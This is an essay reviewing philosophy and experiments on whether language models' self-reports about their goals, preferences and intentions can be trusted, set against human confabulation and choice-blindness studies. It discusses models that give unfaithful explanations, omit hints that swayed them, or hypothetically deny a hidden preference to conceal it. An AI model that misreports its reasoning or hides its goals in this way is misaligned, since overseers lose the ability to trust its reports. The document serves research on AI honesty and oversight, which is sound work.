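# Which self-reports about goals could be trustworthy without mechanistic self-access

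## What a self-report can be about and what would make it trustworthy

A self-report is a statement that a speaker makes about itself. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, readily make such statements. They explain how they reached an answer, state values, announce plans and estimate how often they would behave in a certain way. Developers would like to rely on some of these self-reports, especially those about goals, because tests cover only a small part of what a model will meet in use. One reason for doubt is that models seem to have little mechanistic self-access, the ability to detect and describe the internal processes that cause their outputs. People also lack much of this ability and often give wrong accounts of how they came to a decision, yet they can usually say what they want. Whether the same could be true of a language model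 depends on what its self-report is about.

### Four statements about one decision

Suppose a donor asks an AI assistant which of two charities should get 1,000 dollars. Charity A treats children for parasitic worms and charity B trains guide dogs. The assistant recommends A. Asked about itself, it might then say any of these things:

- "I compared what each charity achieves per dollar." This is a process report, a statement about how an answer or decision came about, such as the steps taken or the factors that caused it.
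- "I prefer A." This is an attitude report, a statement about what the speaker believes, wants, prefers or values.
- "When we come to your second donation, I will recommend A again." This is an intention report, a statement about what the speaker has settled on doing.
- "In cases like this I would pick the health charity nine times in ten." This is a behaviour forecast, a prediction of how the speaker would act in a described situation. Somebody else could make it from evidence alone.

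Each of these can be false while the rest are true. The process report would be false if the word "children" decided the choice and the assistant never compared costs, but the assistant could still prefer A, have settled on A for the second donation, and be right about nine in ten. Real process reports go wrong in cruder ways. For *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini in late 2024 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, ending with a revision in which it said it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no way of doing.

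For an example of a false attitude report, suppose the company that runs the donation site has told the assistant to push A. The assistant admits that it followed an instruction, says it will do so again, and correctly predicts how often it will push A. Its only false report is "I prefer A", because it would pick B without the instruction. People also misreport their attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of Kate, who believes her therapist when he mistakenly tells her that she distrusts her mother. When she repeats this, her report is false too.

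The intention report is false if the assistant has already decided to name B next time, to spread the money around. That doesn't affect its preference for A or the accuracy of its account of the first choice. An intention report can also be true even if the speaker never carries out the intention, because its truth depends on what the speaker has decided at the time of speaking. The forecast may be wrong because the assistant has a poor idea of what "cases like this" include, and the true rate is six in ten.

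An outsider with a log of past recommendations could also make that forecast, perhaps more accurately. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Intentions differ from such forecasts because the speaker can influence the outcome. The philosopher McGeer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks people predict themselves well partly because they can make their predictions come true.

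### Where a model's words about itself come from

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, they give it the opening of an existing text and have it assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. They then adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough training, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. The training text includes many people's explanations of how they wrote a poem or what they care about, which is why Comșa and Shanahan read Gemini's six steps as mimicry of human self-reports.

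Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforce the replies that human or AI raters judge good. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Researchers also fine-tune models for experiments, for example to give a model a preference or a secret.

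A model's persona is the character it speaks as, usually the trained assistant, though prompts can change it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining leaves a model able to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them. They think it is sensible to ascribe goals to that character, much as a reader can discuss what a character in a novel wants, even if ascribing goals to the underlying network is problematic. They leave open whether the network also has some agency of its own.

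The assistant character is not very stable. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open-weight models to play 275 roles and recorded the internal activity for each. The main direction of variation ran from roles such as bard and ghost to roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the default assistant near the consultant end. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near that end, while pressing them to reflect on their own processes moved them away from it. A long enough interview that presses a model to reflect on its goals may therefore end with a different character answering than the one that recommended charity A.

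A model also works within a context window, the text it can take into account at once, which includes the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents. The parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the context does not carry over unless someone builds a memory to store it. So if the assistant resolves in one conversation to recommend A to the next donor, only a standing tendency in the parameters or a saved note could make it follow through. The philosopher Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users are best understood as talking to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. If he is right, a model's report of its intentions is most trustworthy when it concerns the same thread. A claim about what it will do in other threads is more like a prediction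 about other virtual entities.

### Faithfulness, grounding and sincerity

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, want a model's self-reports to be faithful and grounded. A report is faithful when what the model says about its behaviour matches how it behaves. It is grounded when the same internal state that drives the behaviour also causes the report. A third condition, familiar from human testimony, is sincerity, which means that speakers say what they believe.

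Researchers can check whether a self-report is faithful without looking inside the model. They infer from many of its choices how much weight it gives to factors such as price and noise, ask it separately for those weights, and correlate the two sets. Checking whether the report is grounded takes more, because the two sets could match for several reasons. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a Transformer Circuits Thread study of Anthropic's Claude models, requires that the description would have changed accordingly if the internal state had been different. Researchers have to intervene on the state to test this.

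The same study gives an example of a report that is accurate but not grounded. A model may describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. The description is correct and not insincere, but it would stay the same if the model had a different architecture and the same training text.

This matters more for reports about goals. Imagine that a developer trains an assistant to recommend charities with strong evidence behind them and, separately, trains it to say that it values evidence. What the assistant says matches what it chooses, so a researcher who only compares the two will find nothing wrong. A second round of fine-tuning then shifts its choices towards charities near the donor's home. The assistant still says that it values evidence, because nothing connected that statement to its choices. An ungrounded report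 can therefore be accurate for years and then fail to reflect a change in goals, which is what its audience wanted to know about.

Grounding is not enough by itself either. A model with a hidden preference for A might deny having any preference in order to hide it. The preference causes the denial, so the denial is grounded, but it is still a lie. Confabulation is the opposite case, a sincere and plausible account of oneself that is not based on the facts it is supposed to describe. Gemini's revision of the elephant poem may be an example, if sincerity applies to Gemini at all.

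That last doubt is serious, because a statement can be sincere or insincere only if the speaker has a belief for it to match or contradict. When a person's statements conflict, observers look at what she does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a purely conversational model has no firm line between acting and communicating, so when it asserts two contradictory things, it is unclear what evidence should decide which of them it believes. Observers have rather more evidence about an assistant that can move the donor's money, because they can also see what it does with the money. In some cases, the wording alone settles a good deal. Marks and colleagues consider an assistant whose operator wants its instructions kept confidential. It can reply that it does not know them or that it cannot say. Both replies keep the instructions secret, but only "I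 don't know" is untruthful.

Researchers disagree about whether a report counts as introspection when the internal state affects it only through the model's own text. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its outputs are. At a low setting, it looked back over its recent replies, found them consistent, and correctly answered that the temperature was "relatively low". At a high setting, it responded to the same prompt with a garbled denial that it had such a parameter. Comșa and Shanahan accept the correct answer as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting shaped the text and the text shaped the report. The criteria in the Transformer Circuits Thread would exclude it, because they require an internal influence that does not pass through outputs. The stricter rule seems better for reports of goals, because if a model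 infers its goals from its own text, any reader of the transcript could draw the same conclusion and the report adds nothing. Atkinson and colleagues avoid this problem by collecting choices and reports in separate context windows, so the model has no earlier answers to read.

Even under the strict rule, grounding requires less than mechanistic self-access. A person's thirst can cause her to say she is thirsty without her knowing how the brain monitors salt in the blood. Similarly, a single preference inside a model could produce both the recommendation and the words "I prefer A", even if the model cannot accurately describe its own computation. In that case, its attitude reports could be trustworthy although its process reports are invented.

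### What it takes to have a goal

For a self-report to be about a goal, the system must have one. Here, a goal need only be a stable pattern of choice that responds to reasons. The assistant's preference for A is stable if it stays the same when the question is reworded or the charities are listed in a different order. It responds to reasons if the recommendation changes when the donor shows that A already has more money than it can spend, but not when the donor types in capitals. An assistant that always named the charity listed first would have no preference about charities, even though its choices followed a pattern.

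This sense is close to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that on this view very simple creatures can have such attitudes. Readers who object to the word "desire" can use Chalmers's "quasi-desire". Congdon explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) that Chalmers defines quasi-desire the way interpretationists define desire, but stipulates this as the meaning of a new term and doesn't claim that it captures real desire.

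Whether models have goals, even in the thin sense, is disputed. On the "stochastic parrot" view, they string likely words together and want nothing. A related view treats them as cultural technologies, like libraries, which contain the purposes of many people but have none of their own. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) cites the inconsistent answers models may give to different users or prompts as evidence against real beliefs and desires, and treats the question as largely empirical. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more sympathetic to the idea that models have goals but reach a similar conclusion. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals, and find its behaviour in games suggestive but the data inconclusive.

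Inconsistency is ambiguous evidence, though. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish an irrational system, which falls short of norms that apply to it, from an arational one, such as a toaster, to which those norms don't apply. A model that recommends A on Monday and B on Tuesday could be either. Training matters, they argue, because a belief is defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of a purely pretrained model only need to help predict text, whether or not they are true. Such a model may represent the world without believing anything. Fine-tuning that rewards truthfulness can make truth a standard for those states, which can then become beliefs. The argument covers only belief, and they leave desires and intentions for later work.

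In practice, it is also difficult to infer a language model's goals from its behaviour. An observer watching a dog can assume it wants food and infer from its movements where it thinks the food is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that with a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and many combinations of them fit the same behaviour.

It seems best to consider each goal separately, since a model might have a steady preference about charities and none about poetry. Where the sceptic is right that there is no steady preference, an attitude report has nothing to match and an intention report is empty. A behaviour forecast could still be accurate, because it only has to match how often the model does something.

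The thin sense of "goal" does not require any experience of wanting. Lederman and Mahowald explicitly make no claims about consciousness or sentience, and Comșa and Shanahan write "internal states" instead of "mental states" to avoid such claims.

### First-person authority

First-person authority means that others normally accept a speaker's word about her own mind without evidence. For example, when a guest says that she would like the soup, nobody asks her to prove it. This authority can fail, as it does for Kate, and it is weaker when people report what caused their choices than when they report what they want. The well-known experiments on confabulation showed people misidentifying what had influenced their choices. They did not show how well people knew what they wanted.

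Philosophers explain this authority in several ways, three of which bear on language models. On the observational account, people detect their own mental states through an inner monitoring process that resembles perception. On the transparency account, a person answers a question about her own attitude by considering what the attitude is about. In Gareth Evans's example, someone asked whether she believes a third world war is coming considers whether one is coming. Agentialists hold that people have authority over their attitudes because they form and are responsible for them, not because they observe them.

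These accounts require different things of a model. If authority always depended on inner monitoring, a model without reliable access to its own states would have a weak claim to it. The transparency method requires only that the model can think about charities and that its answer about them determines what it then recommends. An agentialist would want to know whether stating a preference commits the model to it, so that the model either acts on the preference or can say what changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the pluralist position that people know different kinds of mental states by different methods. A pluralist could trust what a model says it prefers and still check its forecasts against the log.

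## People and language models that misdescribe how they reached an answer

Much of the doubt about process reports goes back to Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little ability to report how they reach their judgements. Their evidence for this is strong, but whether it also counts against what people say they want depends on which of the participants' statements the experiments showed to be false.

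### Shoppers who named the wrong cause

Nisbett and Wilson set up what looked like a consumer survey in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer". Nisbett and Wilson guess that people were following a shopping habit of holding off on whatever they see first.

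Since the pairs were identical, no feature of the chosen pair could explain why a shopper picked it over the others, so any explanation that cited such a feature was a false process report. A shopper who said that the pair on the right was best was also wrong about the stockings, but she accurately reported which pair she preferred.

The shopper's correct report of her preference supports attitude reports less than it seems to, because she formed that preference on the spot. If the interviewers had shuffled the stockings, she would probably have picked whichever pair was then on the right. Like an assistant that always names the first charity on the list, she had no lasting preference for what she picked, so an interviewer could learn little from her report about what she would buy next week.

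Nisbett and Wilson admit that some shoppers may have suspected the role of position and denied it to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more philosophical objection, that sceptics have confused the decision process with its psychological causes. On this view, a shopper might accurately describe her deliberation (she felt the fabric, then went back to the last pair) without knowing what influenced it. That may be right about introspection, but it doesn't help a developer who asks why an assistant recommended charity A, because the developer wants to know what influenced the recommendation.

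The stockings study was one of several small studies with similar results. In another, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs doubled the rate at which students gave the target words, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. The students explained their answers by saying that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. People also credited causes that had no effect. Students who read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* found it equally moving with or without a description of a baby's messy crib, yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

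Nisbett and Wilson think people produce such explanations by judging which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them. The *Rabbit, Run* study supports this, because students who had not read the crib description predicted almost exactly the effect that its readers reported. On this account, people will often be right when the true cause is obvious, as when a man dislikes a stranger for hitting him.

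Some experts, such as clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, do better and can say at least roughly how much weight they give to different factors. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that these experts are reciting rules they learned in training. They propose testing this by asking a stockbroker what weights she uses and what weights a colleague uses, then checking whether her answers about herself predict her own decisions better than her answers about the colleague do. Blandfort and Pawar ran a similar check on models by comparing forecasts about the model itself with forecasts about AI agents in general.

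Nisbett and Wilson limit their scepticism by granting that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do, a point that later discussions often leave out. They do not test this claim, but say that almost all psychologists and philosophers would accept it.

### People who defended choices they had not made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times per participant, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26 percent if we include swaps they claimed afterwards to have noticed. The similarity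 of the two faces made no difference, though people with unlimited time to choose noticed somewhat more of the swaps.

The researchers call this choice blindness. Many participants justified the choice they had not made, sometimes by citing a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde woman. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. Occasionally an explanation reflected the original choice instead, as when a participant praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn.

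This goes further than the stocking study, because "I preferred this one" is also false. The results are not limited to faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas, and participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing on values. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. A slip of paper then came off the questionnaire, which reversed two of the statements but left the ratings in place. Someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of e-mail now appeared to want to permit it. When the participants read their answers aloud and explained them, 69 percent accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the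 view they had rejected minutes earlier. People were more likely to object to a reversal if they had rated the statement strongly, but they still accepted almost a third of the reversals where their original rating was at the very end of the scale.

In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, people noticed 40 percent of 131 altered answers to political questions, and the alterations led people to defend positions they had not taken. But none of the participants who had named a presidential candidate at the start had changed their voting intention by the end, and that intention mattered most to what they would do.

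All of this assumes that people who don't object to a swap haven't noticed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 41 people who chose between colour photographs on a computer. The computer swapped eight of each person's choices, and an eye tracker measured pupil size, which increases with surprise. Participants objected to 56 percent of the swaps at the time, but afterwards they could identify 84 percent. Ten people never objected, yet even they could identify almost seven of the eight. Nine of those ten explained that they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened at swaps they didn't object to. A participant who notices the swap and justifies the photograph anyway is going along with the experimenter, and is not wrong about what she prefers.

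The black-and-white faces in their second experiment, which are closer to the original materials, gave a weaker result. There, 23 people objected to 60 percent of swaps and later identified only 43 percent. Eight swaps also give people more chances to grow suspicious than three do, and it is easier to believe that a computer made an error than that a photograph changed as it moved across a table. So choice blindness probably does occur, but less often than the 2005 figures suggest.

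Another possibility is that the people who really don't notice the swap have changed their minds. By the time a participant praises the dark hair, she may prefer the dark-haired woman. Grassi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which false outcomes shifted people's preferences. If so, "I prefer her" is true when she says it, and only "I preferred her" is false. She has access to her preference, but a sleight of hand can reverse it. A developer could check an assistant for the same weakness by falsely telling it that it had recommended charity B and seeing whether it now favours B.

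### Carruthers on knowing one's own attitudes by interpretation

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues much more generally that people do not know their own attitudes by introspection. *How we know our own minds* (Carruthers, 2009) compares four accounts of this knowledge and rejects the three that allow for introspection. His own theory, presented in *Knowledge of our own thoughts* (Carruthers, 2011), holds that people learn what they themselves believe, want or intend through the same "mindreading" faculty they use to infer what others think from what they do and say. Peters, in a review of *The Opacity of Mind*, describes this interpretation as swift, unconscious and reliant on sensory channels, which in one's own case also carry inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. On this theory, the guest who says that she would like the soup has quickly drawn a conclusion about herself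 without noticing.

A faculty that infers our attitudes from cues would confabulate whenever the cues misled it. Confabulating would feel the same as being right, which fits the confidence of the people who defended the wrong photograph. Replying to critics, Carruthers (2011) says that his claim covers almost all knowledge of our own attitudes, not all self-knowledge, and that his argument is an inference to the best explanation of the whole body of evidence. A few cases that don't fit would therefore not refute him.

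People ordinarily assume that they are more reliable about their own minds than others are, whatever the mechanism. Carruthers suggests at one point that he can keep this assumption, because people have additional sensory information about themselves. Allen and May, in *Does opacity undermine privileged access?*, doubt that this is enough. If they are right and people really are better judges of their own wants, as Nisbett and Wilson grant, that is a problem for Carruthers's theory.

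But the extra information may matter more than they allow. A review of Carruthers's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls him the heir of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who thought that people know themselves and others in the same ways but from different data. A guest who wonders whether she wants soup can imagine the soup and notice her mouth watering. A shopper who wonders why the right-hand stockings seemed better has seen only one arrangement of them, and the effect of position showed up only in the tally of 52 people's choices. With good evidence about her wants and almost none about their causes, a person interpreting herself will be mostly right about what she wants and often wrong about why. So even if Carruthers is right about the method, reports of attitudes could deserve trust that reports of processes don't.

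### Models that describe a calculation they did not perform

Researchers can sometimes trace how a language model reached a single answer, whereas with people they have to infer the cause of a choice from how a group behaves. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit had to be 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

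The model's explanation describes the method schoolbooks teach, which appears throughout its training text. Training adjusted the model's parameters until its answers to addition problems were right, and the model learned to explain addition by predicting what people write about it. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the method the model uses. Nisbett and Wilson's stockbrokers may also have recited rules when describing their judgements, but they had presumably tried to follow those rules at some point.

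Gemini's account of how it wrote the poem for Comșa and Shanahan is harder to judge, because nobody traced how the model produced the poem. They note that parts of the account could be true in a generous sense. Gemini said it had chosen a simple AABB rhyme scheme, and the rhyme in the first two lines, once written, would have influenced the lines that followed. If the account was mimicry, as they believe, the remark about rhyme was right by luck.

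Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models that write out their reasoning before answering disclose what influenced them. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both models are now several generations old, so these rates are dated.

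The design resembles that of the stockings study, with the hint as the influence instead of the right-hand position on the table. But omitting an influence is different from giving a false explanation. A model might omit the hint because, like the shoppers, it did not detect what had influenced its answer. Or it might have learned in training that good answers don't mention such things, which would make it more like the participants who noticed the swap and kept quiet. The percentages alone can't show which explanation is right. The difference matters a good deal for reports about goals, because better self-access might help in the first case but would not help in the second.

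### What models can detect in themselves

Models sometimes describe themselves correctly. In Comșa and Shanahan's temperature example, Gemini was better at saying whether its temperature was high or low when it first wrote a sentence about elephants, which gave it fresh text to judge from. At the low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At the high setting, it wrote of hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan chose these as illustrations and did not measure how often the method works.

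Gemini openly interprets its own behaviour here, as Carruthers thinks people do privately. Comșa and Shanahan point out a drawback of this method. Any model can continue another model's conversation as if the other model's text were its own. A low-temperature model given the line about quivering scents as its own would presumably report a high temperature. Comșa and Shanahan also suggest that the reasoning could take place in a monologue hidden from the user. The evidence would then be private, but the model would still be reading its own text.

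Jack Lindsey's Transformer Circuits Thread study tested more directly whether a model can detect its own internal states. Lindsey worked with activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. To find the pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded the model's activations as it read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. He counted a trial as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before writing the word, so that it could not have picked up the concept from its own output.

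Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best network layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the commercial models never claimed to detect one. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general tendency to say yes as the explanation for its successes. Some failures were odd, such as the reply "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" after an injection of "ocean".

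The ability depended heavily on the set-up. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without first explaining the injections, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. He also warns that a correct detection can come with invented detail. For example, a model that correctly reports a thought about shouting may add that it feels "overly intense", which nothing in the experiment supports.

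Another of Lindsey's experiments comes close to a choice-blindness test for models. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said the word was an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model said it had intended the word. The transcript was the same both times, so the model's answer also depended on its internal activity before the reply. This is some evidence of grounding for a report about a very small, short-lived intention. The experiment also shows one way to fool the model, since Lindsey had created the intention it claimed.

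*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the injection experiments on models with public weights and traces how the detection works. The models again detected injections at modest rates with no false alarms. Models that had only been pretrained could not do this. One reported an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. In a model whose developers had published every stage of its training, training on imitation of good replies was not enough to produce the ability, which appeared with preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of a better and a worse reply. The mechanism that detects an injection was largely separate from the one that names the concept.

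When the researchers removed the internal direction that makes a model refuse requests, its detection of injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose only from 0 to 7.3 percent. The unaltered model therefore often contained information about the injection but still denied detecting one. Post-training seems to have taught it to deny having inner states whether or not there was something to report.

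None of this makes reports about process more reliable. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish between the content of a person's mind, such as what she is attending to or planning, and the process that produced it. They think people trust their reports about process too much because they do have access to content. A model that detects an injected "bread" is reporting content. It could become perfect at this and still wrongly say that it added two numbers by carrying the 1.

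### The missing premise

Evidence that models give false accounts of how they reach their answers doesn't by itself show that there is no reason to believe them about what they want or intend. People often draw that conclusion, but it requires the further premise that both kinds of report depend on the same ability or come from the same source, so that whatever makes one unreliable also makes the other unreliable.

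For people, there is little support for the premise that bad explanations imply unreliable reports of attitudes. The shoppers gave false explanations and true opinions in the same interview. Choice blindness is the best evidence that attitude reports fail too, but that evidence comes directly from people's false statements about their preferences, not from their bad explanations. Carruthers traces knowledge of attitudes to one faculty, but a faculty can be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. In some experiments, people report their attitudes less accurately after analysing their reasons, which would be strange if giving reasons and reporting attitudes were the same skill.

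A common source for reports about reasoning and reports about preferences is easier to believe in for language models than for people, because models could produce both by imitating their training text. An assistant that says "I compared what each charity achieves per dollar" because careful advisers say such things could say "I prefer A" for the same reason. Both statements would then be ungrounded. But imitation cannot explain every self-report, since some models accurately describe preferences that developers trained into them but never stated. So an invented account of how the assistant compared the charities does not settle whether "I prefer A" is grounded.

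## Knowing what you believe by looking at the world

In a 1982 example from Gareth Evans, a person is asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war. She thinks about armies and alliances, without examining her own mind, and reports her conclusion as her belief. A language model might be able to answer questions about its values in a similar way.

### From the world to one's own belief

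Suppose someone asks Jim whether he believes it is raining. On Evans's method, Jim asks himself whether it is raining and answers in his usual way, perhaps by looking out of the window. *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020) quotes Evans's description of this step, which is to use "whatever procedure I have for answering the question whether p", where p is any statement. If Jim finds that it is raining, he says he believes it is, and if he can't tell, he says he has no belief either way.

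Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, turns this into a rule, "If p, believe that you believe that p." He compares it with a rule to believe that it will rain soon if the clouds are dark grey, which sometimes leads to false beliefs because dark clouds can pass without rain. The rule for belief is safer because following it requires drawing a conclusion from p, and nobody draws a conclusion from a premise without believing the premise. So when someone follows the rule and concludes that they believe it is raining, they do believe it.

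This works even if p is false. Byrne (2011), in *Transparency, Belief, Intention*, borrows the example of a man who believes he will meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller said so. The man is wrong about the stranger but right that he believes he will meet her. Byrne calls such reasoning "strongly self-verifying". There may be exceptions. Vidal (2019), in *El autoconocimiento de las creencias*, argues that a self-deceived person could follow the rule and wrongly conclude that she believes something.

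The rule works only for one's own beliefs. If Jim has a coin in his pocket, that is no reason to think that his colleague Pam believes he has one. This helps to explain why people know their own beliefs better than other people's, and by a different method. The method requires only the ability to reason about the world and the concept of belief, not an inner scanner.

Many philosophers still find the inference strange, because rain is poor evidence about what is in Jim's head. The Blog of the APA's *Looking Without to See Within* presents the problem as a dilemma. If Jim starts from the fact that he has accepted that it is raining, he already knows his own mind and the account is circular. If he starts from the rain itself, his inference is what the philosopher Matthew Boyle calls "mad". This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to explain how Jim is justified, but it matters less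 to a developer listening to an assistant. The developer needs the assistant's reports to be true and to change when its attitudes change, but doesn't need the assistant to be able to defend them.

Doubts about whether models can detect their own internal states don't undermine the method either. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) extended the injected-thought experiments with prompts that pushed a model towards a concept without altering its activations. Four open-weight models often reported these prompts as injections too, which suggests that they were noticing something unusual rather than tampering specifically. But Singh and colleagues criticise the claim that models inspect their hidden states, and treat Evans's procedure as a separate and less demanding kind of self-knowledge.

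### Moore's paradox in people and in models

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could be true, since it often rains without the speaker knowing. She could also sensibly say the same thing about a friend, or about herself yesterday. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, so the second half of the sentence contradicts what the first half conveyed.

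A woman might learn about the weather by looking outside but learn what she believes about it from an unconnected inner gauge. Whenever the gauge was wrong, she could sincerely assert Moore's sentence. Someone who uses Evans's method avoids this because she answers both the question about the weather and the question about her belief with a single judgement. Several philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, including Sydney Shoemaker, go further and argue that because thoughts like Moore's sentence are absurd, a rational thinker must be able to know her own beliefs.

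In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise the absurdity. They gave 11 models with public weights and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 sentences by a speaker called Robin and asked whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" less often than an ordinary sentence about the gate and more often than a contradiction. People rank the three in the same order. Rewording the sentence generally did not make the models accept it more often.

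The models' answers also depended on how Robin was using the words. In one version, a teacher asks her to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment of her own. Reading a line aloud doesn't commit her to it, so she can sensibly add that she doesn't believe it. This context raised acceptance by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not. For an ordinary sentence, it raised acceptance by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

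Zheng and colleagues then asked what Robin might say in each of 12 situations and, separately, which of those situations she might be in if she uttered Moore's sentence, "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In one situation, she has good evidence that the gate is closed but believes that it is open. Most of the models answered that she would not say the sentence there, yet many of the same models picked this situation as a likely one when told that she had said it. They were evidently not interpreting Robin by working out when a speaker would say the sentence. Their written reasoning suggests that they recalled a rule instead, and the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. They caution that the written reasoning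 may not reflect how a model reached its judgement, and that larger commercial models may differ.

All these questions were about Robin. Nobody asked a model whether it believed something it had just asserted, so the experiment does not show that models' statements about their own beliefs are disconnected from their other assertions. Most people never say Moore's sentence and could not explain what is wrong with it. A model might likewise be consistent about itself without being able to work out what Robin means.

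The results do weaken one argument for trusting models. A model that has learned that sentences like "Deception is wrong, but I don't believe that it is" are bad will avoid them, whether or not both halves come from the same judgement. Avoiding Moore's absurdity within a conversation is therefore weak evidence that a model's statements about its beliefs follow its judgements about the world. A more informative test would be to give a model new evidence about the gate and then ask, in separate copies of the conversation, whether the gate is closed and whether the model believes it is. If only one answer changed, the two would have different sources.

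### Extending the method to wants and plans

Wanting something to be true is different from thinking it is true, so Evans's question about the world cannot reveal what someone wants. Andreotta (2021), in *Extending the Transparency Method beyond Belief*, calls the difficulty of extending the method to desires, intentions and other attitudes the Generality Problem. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, whom Byrne quotes, think the problem is fatal. They see no plausible way to turn "What do you want to do?" into a question about the world. Andreotta thinks each kind of attitude has its own question about the world, and constructs a counterpart of Moore's sentence for each to support this.

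Byrne works out what he wants by looking outward, at whether an option is desirable. When a companion asks whether he wants sushi or Indian food, he thinks about the food, the décor and the trip across town. He first tries the rule that if doing something is the best option, you should believe that you want to do it. The rule misses some desires, because he might think the Indian restaurant is best and still want to go to the sushi bar. It also produces false reports. Dinner with a tedious companion might be the best option, because the man would otherwise take offence and refuse to publish Byrne's poetry, but Byrne doesn't want to go.

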